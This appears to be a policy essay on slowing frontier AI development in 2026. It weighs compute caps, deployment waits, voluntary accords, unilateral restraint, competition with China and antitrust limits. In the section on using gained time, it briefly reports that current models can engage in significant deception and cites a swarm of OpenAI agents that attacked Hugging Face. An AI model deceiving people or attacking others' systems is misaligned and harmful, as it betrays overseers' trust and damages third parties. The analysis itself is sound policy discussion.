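Limiting the computing power used for capability research would gain more time. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies publish audited figures on how they use their compute, and then spend at most 15 percent of it on capability research. They roughly estimate that a cap beginning in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. Gan's arrival formula gives a delay of about seven months if capability research's share is cut from 50 to 15 percent at the start of takeoff.

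OpenAI's proposal doesn't specify how long a slowdown would last. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each limit. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI doesn't say what that limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

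The suggested measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text (lower is better). GPT-3.5 scored roughly 0.99, while OpenAI's latest models score less than 0.8, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026).

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Tools for pacing | None until someone uses them |
| Embedded evaluators | None by themselves |
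| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait | 4 to 5 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 15 percent cap on research compute | About a year |
| OpenAI's capability limits | Unknown until someone sets the first one |

Members of the AI Futures Project made most of these estimates, and Gould and Bostock used the group's model, so the agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

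A 60-day wait ends after 60 days whether or not anyone has learned anything. A capability limit ties the delay to the work it is meant to allow, so it could hold for years if safeguards prove difficult. It could also cause no delay if companies accept weak evidence. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, expects the second outcome from a similar scheme, in which a company has to convince auditors that a model is safe. Nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, and companies would press the auditors to approve it anyway. Westover also worries that such a scheme would slow developers down too late.

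### When one developer slows down alone

Anthropic's 14-day wait binds only Anthropic. Gan uses his takeoff model to compare restraint by one developer with a rule that binds all of them. When the three developers in the model race, they finish in 18 months with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. In the first case, one developer cuts its capability research to a fixed share of its compute, and the other two choose their best response.

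| Restrained developer's research share | Rivals' share | Rivals finish after | Catastrophe probability | All finish after, if the limit binds everyone | Catastrophe probability, if the limit binds everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 20 months | 57% | 69 months | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 19 months | 65% | 33 months | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 18 months | 68% | 28 months | 52% |

(Gan reports the probabilities and research shares. All the months except the 69 follow from his arrival formula.)

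Even if one developer almost stops, its rivals finish only two months later than in the full race. The probability of catastrophe falls by 18 percentage points, about 27 percent of the reduction when the same limit applies to all three developers. Most of the 18-point drop comes from the restrained developer's own systems, which then add little to the danger. The probability would still have fallen to about 61 percent if the rivals had carried on exactly as before.

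The rivals slow down a little because each now has roughly an even chance of winning the prize. Arriving a month earlier raises a rival's expected value by about 2.25 percent, compared with 2.5 percent when three developers were level. If the prize were smaller, the rivals could speed up in response to modest restraint.

In Gan's model, each developer chooses one pace for the whole takeoff period, so none of them can offer to slow down on condition that the others do. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can make such an offer, and they may hold back together. Gan's numbers are therefore a good guide to what a company achieves by slowing down quietly, but they may underestimate what it could achieve with a public, conditional offer.

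### An accord without a speed limit

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dated 29 September 2026, with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip company Nvidia. It calls for each company to have internal controls on its models, a team that makes sure the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the results.

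The accord is voluntary and includes no penalties. It also sets no limit on how fast companies develop AI, so in Gan's model each company gains as much from speeding up as before, and the race continues at the same pace. Turning the accord into law would make the audits compulsory but would not change the incentive to speed up.

Audits could still lead companies to do more safety work. To see how much this would help, Gan raises every developer's safety share from 5 to 25 percent of compute. The developers put the other 75 percent into capability research, and the probability of catastrophe falls only to about 54 percent. Adding a common rule on speed lowers it to 4 percent.

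The developers' response is extreme because it leaves no compute for customers, whose payments don't count in Gan's model. A real company needs that revenue, so it would probably speed up less and keep more of the safety gain.

A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), shows what extra safety work could achieve if developers didn't speed up in response. In its scenario, a regulator moves compute from customers to safety research, mostly early in the takeoff period, without changing the dates of new capabilities. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent. Extra labour may therefore provide some of the benefit of extra time, but only if a rule stops developers from using the improvement to go faster.

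### What researchers would do with the time

When people proposed a pause in 2023, Amodei thought they had no good answer for how to use it. The models of that time couldn't act coherently on their own or engage in significant deception. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can do both, which makes them dangerous but also worth studying. Researchers can now examine real failures, such as the swarm of OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face.

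For this reason, alignment research would benefit more from a delay now than it would have in 2023. A delay in 2023 could still have been useful, because governments could have used the time to write laws and companies could have used it to improve their security, and neither task required more capable models.

People who want to slow down also disagree about how to use the time. Amodei would spend an extra year or two on alignment and thinks this could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI's help. Larsen and Dean would therefore use the year gained by their cap to arrange a longer slowdown. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* sets out a plan for such a slowdown, which would last until 2040 and depend on an international agreement.

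If Amodei is right, a year of negotiations would waste some valuable research time. But if Lifland is right, a year spent only on research would leave alignment unsolved, with no agreement to continue the slowdown. Governments can reduce that risk by negotiating while researchers work, since the two tasks mostly need different people.

The design of a slowdown also affects who can use the time. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes Anthropic's promise not to apply a new model to capability research for the first 14 days after training, which lets safety researchers use it first. But Häggström considers the promise hopelessly inadequate. He optimistically supposes that six more generations of Claude follow once recursive self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits would give safety researchers a head start of only 84 days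 in total.

### Chips that accumulate during a pause

If developers paused but kept installing chips, they would restart with far more computing power. In Gan's model, compute quadruples in a year. If all developers stopped capability research for the first 12 months of the takeoff period and then returned to their usual 50 percent share, the arrival formula implies that they would finish 11 months after restarting. Without the pause, takeoff would last 18 months, so a year's pause delays its end by only five months.

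The lost months matter because they come at the most dangerous stage. If the full year's delay lasted until the end of takeoff, the added safety knowledge would make the final training steps about 64 percent less dangerous, compared with about 36 percent if only five extra months remained.

In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) considers it a blunder to halt AI progress and resume later in a worse position. He finds pacing more promising but complains that nobody has explained how it would work.

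A government could prevent the rapid catch-up by limiting research compute after the pause, so that developers followed their original path a year late, as under Gan's learn-then-replay policy. A permanent cap on the share of compute that companies use for research has the same problem, because a fixed share of a growing stock of compute also grows. If compute doubles every six months, the permitted share must halve every six months to keep research compute constant.

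In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), the forum users elifland and romeo would combine a compute cap with a deployment lag if politics allowed it. The cap slows research immediately, while the lag has more lasting benefits.

### Whether foreign rivals would catch up

The United States may be only four to eight months ahead of China, so a year's pause in the United States could let Chinese developers overtake it. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the more important American advantage is computing power, which is about nine times China's.

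Parrack estimates that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research 1.9 times as fast at the same level of capability. If the American developer slowed to its rival's pace, it would keep its lead, and a year's worth of progress would take almost 23 months. That would provide nearly one of the two years Amodei hopes for. But the calculation assumes that export controls keep working and that China doesn't pool its companies' chips in a single project.

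A lead is also worth little if a rival can steal the leader's models. Parrack says one of the main benefits of pacing is time to protect American models from spies. The AI Futures Project argues that an American slowdown would slow Chinese companies too, because the models they could copy or steal would be less capable.

Pacing might not slow development overall. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and Parrack suggests that a steadier pace could avoid such setbacks. If so, pacing would prevent accidents but not add much time for alignment work.

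Amodei and Lifland draw different conclusions from the competition with China. Amodei rejects a pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without losing its lead. Lifland thinks alignment needs several years. No plausible American lead is that long, so the case for a slowdown of that length depends on an agreement with China.

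### Patients who cannot wait

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares deciding when to launch superintelligence to a heart patient deciding when to have a bypass. The operation might kill the patient immediately, but without it the risk of a fatal heart attack accumulates daily. Whether to wait depends partly on whether a more skilful surgeon is likely to become available.

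A simple calculation shows how much the benefit of waiting depends on how fast safety work reduces risk. Suppose that superintelligence either kills everyone or greatly extends the life of everyone still alive, and that 0.7 percent of people die during each year of waiting. If a year of safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk, people alive today gain from waiting until the risk falls to about 7 percent. If it removes only a hundredth, they gain from waiting only until the risk falls to about 41 percent.

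How much a delay benefits people alive today therefore depends mainly on how quickly safety research progresses during it. In Gan's model, a year of safety research removes most of the remaining danger, which strongly favours waiting. Someone who thinks researchers would learn almost nothing in that time should want to launch sooner, even if the risk is high.

In Bostrom's models, accepting considerable risk is often the better choice, but the models include only people who already exist. Including future generations would strengthen the case for waiting longer, because a catastrophe would prevent their lives, while a delay of a few years would make little difference to them. Even a short delay would harm people alive now. About 20 million people would die of all causes in the four months that a 60-day wait would add, although superintelligence couldn't have saved them all.

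### Who benefits from a slower race

A common rule that delays every company by the same amount preserves their order, which suits the leader. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei called for a slowdown. Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture" for supporting regulation, meaning that the rules would serve the companies they are supposed to control.

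Karpf agrees with Amodei about the danger of a commercial race but doesn't trust the industry to restrain itself. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he notes that Amodei was not concerned enough to delay Anthropic's stock market launch. He also criticises Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Bank supervisors have influence because the government can impose serious penalties.

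The November proposals address part of this criticism. Amodei wants the government to be able to block dangerous models, including those a company uses only internally. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* as saying that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas and that compliance shouldn't protect companies from liability. A company that only wanted protection from rivals and regulators would be more likely to ask for the opposite.

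The details could still favour large companies. Compulsory audits cost a large company little but could keep a small newcomer out of the market, unless the law exempts developers whose models pose less danger. Having fewer competitors might slow the race, according to Gan's model, but it would concentrate power. OpenAI lists preventing such concentration among the benefits of competition.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's self-interest is a good reason to let someone else set the pace but a weak reason to reject slowing down, because a policy that benefits the company proposing it can also reduce the risk to everyone else.

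### Whether competitors may agree to slow down

Antitrust law generally stops rival companies from agreeing to offer their customers less. Amodei acknowledges that some coordination that would help with pacing is legally difficult and needs government support. According to Gan, even the White House Accord may raise antitrust concerns because the companies promised to meet regularly to set standards, although those standards concern safety rather than speed.

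An agreement by every company to improve its models more slowly would raise a more direct concern, because customers who pay for the best available model would lose something. But several executives can publicly support the same policy without having agreed to anything.

Gan also notes that the US Department of Justice evaluates qualifying joint work on standards under a "rule of reason", weighing its benefits against the harm to competition. He thinks his model supports treating limits on research speed differently from agreements on prices or output, but he doesn't claim that an antitrust exemption would be harmless.

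A law that set the same limit for every company would avoid much of the legal uncertainty, because no company would have to make an agreement with its rivals. The uncertainty is therefore a stronger objection to a private pact than to Amodei's legislative proposals. Before such a law passes, though, it may make companies that want to slow down together afraid even to discuss it.

### Time for public deliberation

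Amodei wants more time so that developers can work on alignment and society can deliberate about how to use AI. These don't compete much for resources, because both can happen in the same months and a public debate needs hardly any chips. But alignment work has researchers, budgets and companies that want results, while a delay wouldn't make anyone similarly responsible for organising the debate.

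The main mechanisms in the 2026 proposals don't reserve time for ethical deliberation either. Amodei's waiting period ends after a set number of days unless an agency extends it. The White House Accord provides for audits of companies' controls. According to Constantin, OpenAI says society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but a company could go past one of OpenAI's proposed limits by showing that it had enough safeguards, even if society hadn't decided.

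The length of the delay also matters. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, a group of 99 randomly chosen citizens and a chairperson, spent five months considering the country's abortion law in 2016 and 2017, and the referendum took place 13 months later. A 60-day wait would add four months, which is less time than the assembly alone took. The year or two that Amodei hopes for might be enough for the whole process if it started at once.

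A legislature could reserve time for deliberation by forbidding a particular step until the deliberation has taken place. For example, it could bar companies from letting AI run all their research without human supervision until elected representatives had held hearings and voted. Developers that had finished their safety work would then have a reason to want the public debate to start early, because they couldn't take that step until it was over.
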